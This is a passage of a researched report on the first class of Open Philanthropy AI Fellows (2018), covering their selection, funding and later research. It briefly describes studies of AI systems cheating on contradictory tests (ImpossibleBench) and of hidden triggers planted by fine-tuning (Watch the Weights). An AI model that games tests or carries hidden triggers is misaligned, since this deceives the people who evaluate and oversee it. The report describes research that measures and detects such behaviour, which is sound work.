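# The first Open Philanthropy AI Fellows (2018): selection, research and later careers

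## How were the seven fellows chosen, what did they receive and what was expected of them?

The Open Phil AI Fellowship gave multi-year funding to PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, awarded the first fellowships in May 2018 to seven people: Aditi Raghunathan, Chris Maddison, Felix Berkenkamp, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown and Ruth Fong. Four more classes followed, the last in 2022. Open Philanthropy funded the fellowships through its programme on risks from advanced AI, but the fellows were free to choose their research, and most were not safety researchers.

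Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a separate organisation in 2017. It recommends grants, which are funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it recommended about $40 million in 2017 for work on risks from advanced AI. A single grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, made up $30 million of that. Over five years, the whole first class of fellows cost about 3% of that 2017 total.

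### Why a funder worried about AI paid for PhDs

Open Philanthropy thought that AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It expected the change would most likely be for the better, but it also saw serious risks. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued for funding work on these risks because far less was being done than would be useful, and a philanthropist could help bring more people into the work.

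Daniel Dewey (2017), the programme officer for AI risk, turned this into a plan in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk from the year before the awards. Dewey put the chance of AI having an impact on that scale within about 20 years at more than 10%, and sorted the dangers into two kinds. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies might react to the prospect, for instance by racing each other. Misalignment risks come from the systems themselves, which might not reliably do what their operators want.

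Dewey illustrated misalignment with a picture of a panda. It was an adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, in a way that makes a model get it wrong. The model was a neural network, a program built from layers of simple numerical units. A network is trained by showing it examples and adjusting the strengths of the connections between units until its answers are right. This one was meant to classify pictures as a human would, but it was easy to find pictures on which it did something completely different. Dewey presented this as a simple example of misalignment and warned that it was far from the whole problem.

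The plan was field-building, which means spending to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem rather than to buy a specific result. Dewey argued for it partly because a funder can at least track whether a field is growing, but cannot rerun the long-term future to see which intervention helped. Dewey acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy.

Dewey thought academic machine learning already had people with the right skills to work on misalignment. But the work needed professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on the problems, and workshops where they could meet, and each of these depended on the others. Open Philanthropy had so far reached students mainly through grants to their professors. A fellowship would support students directly, early enough in their careers for them to explore. Dewey was "quite bullish" about the idea,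 but Open Philanthropy had never run such a programme, and Dewey expected the start to be "experimental and iterative".

### The class of 2018

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) shows that the seven were at different stages and worked on very different topics. Raghunathan was a second-year student at Stanford under Percy Liang, whose lab had received one of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2017. Raghunathan aimed to make machine learning systems provably reliable and fair, especially when an adversary is trying to fool them.

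Berkenkamp, at ETH Zurich, worked with Andreas Krause and with Angela Schoellig of the University of Toronto on robots that learn in the real world. Such robots often use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. An error can wreck a robot, so Berkenkamp wanted learning algorithms that respect physical limits and have theoretical safety guarantees. Fong, at Oxford, worked under Andrea Vedaldi and tried to understand and explain what neural networks represent internally.

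The other four fellows' research was further from AI safety. Maddison, also at Oxford, was supervised by Yee Whye Teh and Arnaud Doucet while working as a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. Maddison studied mathematical tools for fitting large, flexible models and drawing inferences from them. Gauthier, in the brain and cognitive sciences department at MIT, built computational models of how people acquire and understand language, supervised by Roger Levy and Joshua Tenenbaum. Brown, at Carnegie Mellon under Tuomas Sandholm, worked on imperfect-information games such as poker, in which players cannot see all the relevant information. Janner was finishing a bachelor's degree at MIT that summer before starting a PhD at Berkeley, and hoped to give machines something like human flexibility in solving problems by using representations that combine simpler parts.

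Several of the fellows already had impressive records. Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Maddison was a founding member of the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. They would probably have done well without the fellowship, so it is hard to credit it with what they did later.

### Selection

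More than 180 people applied, and fewer than 4% were chosen. Open Philanthropy named four criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a central focus of the applicant's research. Any funder of doctoral students might use the first three. The fourth tied the fellowship to Open Philanthropy's concern about AI's impacts, but it is the hardest to see in the result, since none of the seven published profiles mentions risks from advanced AI.

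Perhaps the fellows expressed the interest in their applications. Fong did speak about risk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, but she meant failures such as AI reflecting human biases, and the remedies were interpretable systems and a more diverse group of people building them. Those concerns are serious, but quite different from the ones in Dewey's talk.

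Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for examining the grant. Open Philanthropy seems never to have published the stages of the 2018 competition, the names of any other judges, the shortlist, or its reasons for choosing these seven. A later call for applications gives a few hints about the process. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Asya Bergal (2021) asked for applications by the end of October and letters of recommendation a week later. The awards for that round date from the following April, which left about half a year for selection.

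### The money

Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) put the total for the seven at about $1,135,000 over five years, and Oxford's notice about Fong gave about $1.1 million. Open Philanthropy later listed $1,245,000. Both totals were estimates, because future university charges and exchange rates were unknown. Exchange rates mattered because three of the seven were studying in Britain or Switzerland. Open Philanthropy did not explain the extra $110,000, but a revised estimate of tuition or exchange rates would account for it.

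The later figure averages about $178,000 per fellow. Few of the fellows can have received close to that, because the cost of an award depended on how much of the PhD was left. Later rounds funded students by the year. For the 2019 round, GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, an entry in a Rutgers University funding directory, lists a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees for each year through the fifth year of the PhD. The 2020 terms were the same, according to UCSB GradPost, a graduate student news site. In 2021 Bergal offered the same amounts for up to five years, with possible renewal, and invited students who already had other funding to apply for the sake of the mission and the community.

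The 2018 announcement contains only the total and the five-year span, so it is unconfirmed whether the first class had exactly these terms. If it did, Janner could have received $250,000 in stipend and research money, plus tuition. Raghunathan, with about three years left, would have received $150,000 plus tuition. An average of $178,000, including tuition, fits a class in which most members were already well into their degrees.

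### A "broad mandate"

Open Philanthropy gave the fellows what it called a broad mandate. They were to work out for themselves which research was most valuable, discuss it with students and professors who shared their interests, and then do whatever they judged best for how AI turns out. The published terms didn't require a particular topic or any output. The 2020 call was explicitly open to students interested in any research topic within AI.

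Open Philanthropy also wanted a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and it planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers. The idea seems to have been roughly to pick very able people with some interest in the long-term effects of AI, introduce them to others who had thought about the subject, and trust their judgement about what to do next. This is a reasonable approach if, as Dewey believed, able people see the problems once somebody explains them. It also left fellows free to think the problems over and carry on exactly as before.

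In 2018 Open Philanthropy also tried to bring people into technical AI safety more directly, by recommending about $159,000 over two years in scholarships for two AI researchers. Dewey was again the investigator, and the grant came from the same AI risk programme. The scholarships were meant for early-career researchers who were both qualified and "value-aligned", which presumably means that they already shared Open Philanthropy's concerns. The fellowship announcement contains no such phrase, and unlike the two scholarship recipients, the seven fellows were not necessarily expected to work on safety.

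Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, made the same point in an online discussion about funding young researchers. When another participant counted the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Olsson replied that they were mostly not "AI safety" researchers. The participant answered that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, and dropped them from the comparison. A funder can easily defend paying for safety research by listing the research. If most of the fellows were doing something else, the defence has to rest on what they, or the people around them, did afterwards because of the fellowship. Olsson chose not to set out the whole case for the programme in that discussion.

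The early record fits Olsson's description. By December 2018, most of what the fellows had published had little to do with AI safety. Exceptions included an essay Gauthier wrote after a workshop that year. But it was too early to judge the fellowship by these publications, because seven months is a very short time in academic research and many of the papers from those months must have been under way before the award.

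### Later classes and the end of the programme

The programme soon grew, and the competition stiffened.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Amount | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021, per Open Philanthropy | 397 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
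| 2021, per Good Ventures | more than 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | not published | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The cost per fellow jumped in 2019, probably because seven of the eight fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) were at American universities, where tuition is high, and at least four of them were in their first two years or had yet to begin. For 2020, Open Philanthropy reported more than twice as many applicants as the year before, and Olsson joined Dewey as an investigator.

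The two funders give different figures for the 2021 class. The text of Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives four fellows and $1,000,000, but five profiles follow it. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives five fellows and $1,300,000. Five is almost certainly right. The $300,000 difference is about the size of one long award, so most likely somebody added a fifth profile to Open Philanthropy's page without updating the totals. With five fellows in 2021, the program's five classes had 41 fellows and cost about $9 million.

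Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) give the same total for 2022. The average was low that year partly because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. The 2022 announcement no longer included the sentence about regular gatherings that had regularly appeared in earlier ones.

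By 2022 the fellows had changed too, so the first class is a poor guide to what the programme became. At least seven of the eleven profiles from 2022 describe work on aligning AI with human values or on keeping it safe as it becomes more capable, compared with none in 2018. The four official criteria were the same in both years, so either the pool of applicants or the selectors had shifted towards safety. There is no published account of the selection, so there is no way to tell which.

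There was no class of 2023. The list of classes in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* still ended at 2022 in November 2025, and Open Philanthropy appears not to have publicly announced or explained the programme's end. The Future of Life Institute continued to offer its own PhD fellowships on nearly identical terms, with up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research. According to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, these were expressly for AI existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that threaten humanity as a whole. That programme has now stopped taking applicants too, at least for a while. The institute's *Fellowships* announced a pause for autumn 2026 so that the institute could rethink its direction.

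There also seems to be no public evaluation of the Open Phil fellowship. Open Philanthropy completed an internal review of its AI grants in 2017, before it chose the first fellows, and Karnofsky said it might publish a summary. A year later, he wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that a team to assess the impact of grants was at an early stage. That review of the year does not mention the fellowship. The lack of a public evaluation is disappointing because the programme's original attraction was that a funder could measure the growth of a field.

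### Three grades of safety relevance

In the absence of an official verdict, the fellows' research itself has to serve as evidence, and for that it helps to have a fixed scale. Three grades are enough:

- **Direct safety work** is research whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from, or loss of control over, advanced AI systems. A method for catching a model that conceals its intentions would count.
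- **Adjacent work** is research on reliability, safe learning or interpretability that safety researchers can use but that was not aimed at advanced AI. A tool that shows a hospital why its scan-reading software made a mistake belongs here.
- **General work** is research that makes AI systems more capable or better understood, with no particular safety aim, such as a faster way to train a network.

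Direct and adjacent work differ in their stated aim, even where the mathematics is identical. Adjacent and general work differ in their subject. Reliability, safe learning and interpretability count as adjacent, and a result does not move up a grade just because safety researchers later found it useful. The grades measure relevance to safety, not quality.

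## What did Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Fong find about making AI reliable and understandable?

Of the seven fellows, Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Fong worked on the subjects closest to AI safety. Each had published an important paper on their subject before May 2018, so the fellowship didn't lead them to it and at most helped them continue.

### Raghunathan: proofs against attack

Adversarial examples like Dewey's panda are a security problem because an attacker can construct them on purpose. In the years before the fellowship, researchers kept proposing defences and testing them against known attacks, and then someone would invent a stronger attack. One defence lasted five days, and one group of attackers broke seven of the defences published at a single 2018 conference.

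Testing a network against known attacks proves little because it gives only a minimum for how often the best possible attack would succeed. If the best known attack fools a network on 10% of images, the best possible attack fools it on at least 10%, and perhaps on all of them. A defender needs a maximum, but computing the exact worst case could take hours for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred units. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) instead used a looser maximum that a computer could find quickly. Their method yields a certificate, a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a model's answer on a given input.

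They allowed an attacker to change every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The margin is the network's score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one, and an attack succeeds if it pushes the margin above zero. An attack can raise the margin by at most 0.1 times the steepest slope anywhere within the attacker's reach, where the slope is the sum of the margin's sensitivity to each pixel. Some earlier defences had reduced the slope only at the original image, so the margin could still rise sharply for images very close to it, and stronger attacks found those images.

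Finding the steepest slope is hard in general. But in a network with one hidden layer of units between input and output, the image affects the slope only by changing how strongly each hidden unit responds to a small change, a number between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let these numbers take any values in that range, including combinations that no real image would produce. This can only raise the maximum slope, so the proof remains valid.

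The worst combination was still too hard to find exactly, so they loosened the problem once more, with a technique from 1995 called a semidefinite relaxation. It replaces the products of the unknown numbers with the entries of a matrix, and drops the requirement that all the entries come from one consistent set of numbers. The matrix only has to be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that turns the search into one that standard software can solve. In symbols, where f is the margin, x the image and ε the limit of 0.1:

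f(attacked x) ≤ f(x) + ε · (steepest slope) ≤ f(x) + ε · (semidefinite bound)

If the last quantity is below zero for every wrong answer, the image has its certificate.

This bound was too high to be useful for ordinary networks, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to keep it low by adding the bound to the quantity that training minimises. Solving the full semidefinite problem at every training step would have been slow, so they used a mathematical shortcut called duality to get a valid bound without solving it.

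They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trained network misread 4.2% of unaltered digits, and no attack within the limit could make it misread more than 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised the error rate to about 16%, so the true worst case is between about 16% and 35%. An error rate of 35% on handwritten digits is very poor by ordinary standards, but the guarantee also covered attacks that nobody had thought of.

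The network had only one hidden layer of 500 units. J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, who developed a different certificate at the same time, could already handle deeper networks and lowered the guaranteed error to 5.7% with one of them. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented a tighter relaxation that works for any number of layers. It lowered the bound on the 500-unit network from 35% to 20% without retraining. It also guaranteed an error of at most 18% for a four-layer network that had not been trained with certificates in mind.

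That precision took a lot of computation. The first method needed about eight hours for a whole model, and the second needed around 25 minutes for each image. Neither covers attacks that make large, visible changes, such as putting a sticker on an object, because nobody has a good mathematical definition of such changes.

Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged an award from the Future of Life Institute and another from the Open Philanthropy Project. The second might be the fellowship, but it could equally be the 2017 grant to Liang's lab.

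Raghunathan then studied the side effects of training. Training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed that this can happen even when some model could handle both perfectly, and that extra unlabelled data can help remove the conflict. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new task, can also have side effects. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared adjusting a whole network with adjusting only its last layer. Adjusting the whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy on familiar kinds of data but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds.

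Raghunathan received a PhD from Stanford in 2021, was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in 2022. The Open Philanthropy fellowship was one of several sources of funding. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* also lists a Google PhD fellowship and a 2022 fellowship from its own AI2050 programme. Open Philanthropy's support continued after the PhD, since ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, a conference biography, lists it with Apple and Google as a funder of the Carnegie Mellon group.

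The group now works mostly on language models. Continuing the work on fine-tuning, Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues found that teaching a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on information from the user when that information conflicts with what the model learned earlier. Schmidt Sciences suggests that developers could track this decline as an early warning, since scores on standard tests may be rising at the same time. The group has also worked on Memorization Sinks, a training method that keeps memorised text separate from general skill. In a 2026 talk at Princeton University, Raghunathan presented it as a way to build models that can unlearn things more easily.

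Two papers from 2026, both listed in ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi*, come closer to the worries in Dewey's talk. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave AI systems programming tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A system can pass only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for behaviour that fine-tuning had added to a model, including hidden triggers, by examining changes in the strengths of its connections. A Carnegie Mellon University publication list also includes a June 2026 paper by Raghunathan and others on making tests for AI agents harder to cheat.

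Raghunathan is not an author of *Safety Pretraining* (2025), so the paper has no bearing on the grade here. It can be mistaken for part of this work because it came from the same university and one of its lead authors, Sachin Goyal, often writes with Raghunathan. Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered and rewrote harmful text before training a model on it, which cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

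Raghunathan's grade is **adjacent** because her stated goal has consistently been to make machine learning reliable and robust, and the certificates concern small image classifiers. *Watch the Weights* is arguably direct safety work, so a grade for the last two years alone might be higher.

### Berkenkamp: learning without crashing

A program that learns to play a video game can lose thousands of times without doing any harm, but a robot that learns by trial and error may damage itself or hurt somebody. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce good results only by the end of training, and it may try dangerous actions before then. Berkenkamp gave the example of a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored by steering at random. To learn safely, a system has to determine before it acts whether it will be able to recover.

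Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) offered a way to do this in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, a year before the award. They took the central idea from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. A marble in a bowl illustrates it. The marble's height is zero at the bottom and positive everywhere else. If every step from a point below the rim takes the marble lower, then a marble that starts below the rim can never escape over it and will eventually settle at the bottom.

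A Lyapunov function plays the part of height for a more complicated system. It assigns a number to every state the system can be in, with zero at the goal. For a robot, a state might consist of its position and speed, and the energy of the system is often a good candidate for the function. If v is the function, the controller must satisfy

v(next state) < v(current state)

for every state below the rim except the goal itself. The states below the rim then form a region from which the system can always recover. This is convenient because it replaces a question about the whole future with a check of a single step.

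But the check requires knowing the next state, which the robot is still learning to predict. Berkenkamp and colleagues started with a rough physical model and learned its errors from data. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an error band, narrow near existing measurements and wide far from them. A state passes the check only if v falls even in the worst case within the band. The computer checks a grid of states and adds a margin to cover the states in between.

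The algorithm then repeats a cycle. It improves the controller and finds the highest rim below which every state passes the check. Among the actions in that region whose pessimistic outcome stays inside it, the algorithm picks the one with the most uncertain outcome. It tries the action, records the result and updates the model. More data narrows the error bands, so more states pass and the safe region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, an idealised version never leaves the region it can recover from. They also proved that it eventually explores about as far as a learner that knew the dynamics almost exactly from the start.

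The proof rests on some demanding assumptions:

- Somebody must supply a controller that is already safe in a small region, along with a suitable Lyapunov function.
- The system must respond smoothly and without randomness, so that a slight change of action never has a wildly different effect.
- The error bands must really contain the truth. If they are too narrow, the guarantee fails.
- The number of grid points grows explosively with the number of quantities that describe the system, which rules out a robot with many joints unless somebody finds a cleverer grid.

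The experiment used only a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with a motor too weak to right it once it had tipped beyond a certain angle. The starting model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. To learn faster, however, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower error bands than the theory called for. These bands hold for each state separately, not for all states at once, so the full theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Berkenkamp had tried related methods on a real quadrotor drone in 2016, but those tuned a controller for one particular task.

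Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. With Spencer Richards and Krause, Berkenkamp trained a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function, so nobody had to supply one by hand. With Torsten Koller and others, he combined safe exploration with planning several steps ahead. Other researchers are evidently still building on the approach. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), which addresses the problem for partly random systems, cites at least five of Berkenkamp's other papers on safe exploration.

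After his PhD, Berkenkamp moved to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, the German engineering company's AI research unit, where he continued to work on safe exploration. For example, he worked with Alessandro Bottero and others on how to choose the experiments that reveal the most about which actions are safe. This research suits an engineering company because its machines can do damage while they learn.

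The 2017 paper had Swiss, Canadian and German-Swiss funding, and none from the fellowship, which began in 2018. Berkenkamp's work is **adjacent** because it is entirely about safe learning, but for physical machines. It has a small link to AI safety research, in that Berkenkamp and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda, when they wrote that safety in reinforcement learning was still largely an open problem. Their method needs a list of measurable states and a clear account of which ones are recoverable, and it's hard to see what either would be for a language model that gives advice or writes code.

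### Fong: finding what a network looks at

Fong studied how to tell why a network gave a particular answer. By 2017, many programs produced heatmaps, pictures in which bright areas supposedly mark what influenced the network's answer. They often looked convincing, but it was unclear what the brightness meant. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, proposed finding the smallest part of the image whose removal makes the network stop giving that answer, an explanation that anyone could check.

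The method places a mask over the image, with a value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 1 the pixel stays as it is, and at 0 the computer blurs it heavily. The computer then searches for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + (the network's score for its original answer on the masked image)

The sum measures how much of the image the mask removes. The second term is low when the network no longer recognises the object. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The best mask removes little of the image but makes the object much harder for the network to recognise.

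A naive version of this search finds masks with strange swirls or sharp edges that confuse the network without hiding the object. In effect, it produces adversarial examples, the problem Raghunathan studied. Fong and Vedaldi dealt with this by using a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes in it, and shifting the image slightly at random during the search so that the mask couldn't depend on exact pixels.

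In an image of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The network had probably learned the wrong association because its training pictures of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars. For a picture of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the network's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Across many images, Fong and Vedaldi's masks led to the smallest boxes that suppressed the answer. The masks did worse at pointing to objects in cluttered scenes, where they were right 37% of the time, compared with 51% for the best rival method.

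Fong, Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi improved this method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). In the original method, the mask changed with the setting of the balance λ, so they instead fixed the mask's area, say at 10% of the image, and searched for the region of that size with the greatest effect on the network's output. Repeating this for several sizes shows how much of the image the network needs.

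These findings show what affects a network's answer, but not whether knowing this helps people. The two remedies in Fong's 2018 statement to the University of Oxford were interpretable systems and a more diverse group of developers. Both depend on people being able to notice when something is wrong.

After Oxford, Fong moved to Princeton and worked with Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) to build *HIVE*, a standard way of measuring whether visual explanations are useful to people. They tested four existing explanation methods in 19 studies with 950 online participants. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image to examples from training. The studies did not include Fong's own masks.

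Most of the studies used photographs of birds, which few participants could identify, and the researchers generally hid the species names. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Task, with bird photographs | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
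|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right answer when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right answer when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever method they saw. GradCAM helped them a good deal when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, which is when people most need help, they did about as well as if they had guessed. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between people's confidence in a prediction and the automatic scores that researchers use to rate heatmaps, including the pointing test that Fong and Vedaldi had used in 2017.

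Each HIVE study had only 50 participants, who were not bird experts and had nothing at stake. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objected that HIVE asked people to rate vague qualities too finely and hid numbers that the prototype methods rely on. Kim and colleagues had simplified those explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in trial runs, which is itself a bad sign for the methods. The objection about hidden numbers concerns ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so it does not affect the GradCAM result.

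HIVE has the clearest link to Open Philanthropy of any paper by these three fellows. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy as a supporter of both Fong and Olga Russakovsky, the Princeton professor who led the project with her. They also list the US National Science Foundation and Princeton as supporters. The Rhodes Trust had supported Fong earlier, at Oxford.

Fong later began teaching computer science at Princeton and has kept working on explaining AI to people. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Fong and colleagues let 24 participants adjust the explanations. This gave people more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but also created new difficulties. The researchers recommended limiting the number of options.

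Fong's work is also **adjacent**, because that grade covers interpretability and her stated concerns were bias and the failures of systems already in use. She also co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders can check. That is closer to the fellowship's interest in the large-scale effects of AI, but one report with dozens of authors is too little to change the grade.

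## What did Maddison, Janner and Gauthier work on, and did it touch on AI safety?

Maddison and Janner mostly developed general methods for training AI systems, while Gauthier used such systems to study how people understand language. None of them made AI safety a main subject, but each addressed it at least once. Maddison later co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents for dangerous mistakes, Janner helped with one on keeping robots in familiar situations, and Gauthier wrote an essay questioning whether early safety research would last.

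### Maddison: turning a choice into a blend

During training, the computer calculates how a network's error would change if each connection were slightly stronger, then adjusts each connection a little to reduce the error. The gradient is the full set of these rates of change, and it is only useful if small changes in the connections cause small changes in the result.

Choosing one option from a list breaks this. Suppose part of a network scores three options and passes on only the one with the highest score, for instance to decide which part of a picture to examine next. Raising a lower score slightly doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the score. If the score rises enough to become the highest, the output jumps, and there is no slope at the jump.

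Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, replaced the choice with a blend. During training, the network passes on a mixture of all the options, with shares that add up to 1:

share of option k = exp((log αₖ + Gₖ)/λ) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/λ)

Here α is the weight the network learns for an option, G is random noise drawn separately for each option, and λ is a "temperature" that sets how even the blend is. The noise makes the outcome random, but the noise's distribution doesn't depend on the weights, so the computer can treat each draw as a fixed number and calculate how the shares respond to a small change in any weight.

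Take three options with weights of 2, 0.5 and 1. An ordinary random choice would pick them 57%, 14% and 29% of the time. Adding G to the logarithm of a weight is the same as multiplying the weight by a random number, exp(G). If those numbers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, the third option wins this draw:

| Option | Weight | Random multiplier | Product | Share at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
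| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 17% | less than 0.01% |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 98% |

The network passes on a mixture of the options at the higher temperature and something close to a single option at the lower one. At any temperature, an option's weight determines how often it gets the largest share. After training, the network can therefore go back to choosing a single option, using the weights it has learned.

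If the temperature is too high, the network may come to rely on precise mixtures and do worse when it has to choose one option, while a temperature that is too low brings back the original problem, because the shares hardly respond to the weights except near a tie. For three options, a cautious rule in the paper gives a temperature of 0.5 or less.

In one test, a network had to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The main method for comparison was VIMCO, then one of the best ways to train a network that makes discrete choices. With five random samples per training example, a two-layer network scored 52.7 with the Concrete distribution and 53.5 with VIMCO, where lower is better. With 50 samples, VIMCO had the better score, 50.2 to 52.0. VIMCO also generally did better at modelling whole images when the connections between layers were linear, the simplest kind.

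The Concrete distribution wasn't clearly more accurate, but it was much more convenient because it worked in ordinary machine learning software without special code. Another group published the same basic idea at the same time under the name Gumbel-Softmax. The University of Toronto's biography *Chris J. Maddison* describes the gradient techniques Maddison developed as standard tools in deep learning.

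All of this happened about 18 months before the award. Maddison's CV lists a Google DeepMind scholarship and a research job at DeepMind, both from 2016 to 2020, alongside the Open Philanthropy fellowship from 2018 to 2020. Much of his research in the fellowship years was on faster or better-understood ways of training models. He also wrote a chapter on techniques for explaining AI for a 2019 policy guide from the International Technology Law Association.

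Maddison became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in 2020, and his clearest step towards AI safety came after that. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which he co-wrote, presents a way to test agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a banking service. Testing an agent on real accounts could do damage, and building a safe replica of every tool takes a lot of work. The paper's method, ToolEmu, uses a second language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to send a payment, the second model generates a plausible reply, and the agent continues as if the payment had gone through.

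This makes it easy to look for dangerous mistakes, including mistakes with tools that nobody has built yet. But the second model may invent a reply that no real tool would give, so somebody has to check that a failure could really happen before counting it as evidence about the agent.

Maddison now says on his website that he studies how the structure of data leads to new abilities in AI systems, and that he plans to build systems for medicine and biology that can learn from little data. He also holds an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, as Raghunathan did. In 2026 the University of Toronto listed him as on leave.

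Two of Maddison's former PhD students, Dami Choi and Daniel Johnson, work at Transluce. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce as one of four outside organisations assessing its models' alignment and safeguards. This is a connection to AI safety, but it is hard to attribute to the fellowship, which ended in 2020, the year Choi and Maddison began working together at Toronto.

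Maddison's grade is **general**. ToolEmu is arguably direct safety work, but it is one paper in a career spent mainly on better ways of training and using models.

### Janner: practising in an imperfect model

Reinforcement learning usually takes an enormous number of attempts, which is a problem for robots because they wear out. One remedy is to learn a model of the world, a program that predicts what will happen after each action, and let the robot practise inside it.

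Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors compound. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would have a 63% chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps. A learner can also exploit the errors by finding a way to move that earns high rewards in the model but fails in reality.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, replaced a few long practice runs with many short ones. Their method repeats a cycle:

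1. The robot acts in its environment, and the computer records each state it passes through.
2. A group of neural networks learns from these records to predict what follows each action.
3. The computer picks a recorded state at random and simulates k steps from there, using the robot's current policy, its rule for choosing actions.
4. The policy learns from many of these short simulations, and the robot then acts again.

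Since every run branches off from a real state, errors have only k steps in which to build up. To choose k, Janner and colleagues worked out how far the policy's real performance could fall below its performance in the branched runs. Their formula simplifies to:

shortfall ≤ 2r/(1 − γ) · [γᵏ · p/(1 − γ) + k · m]

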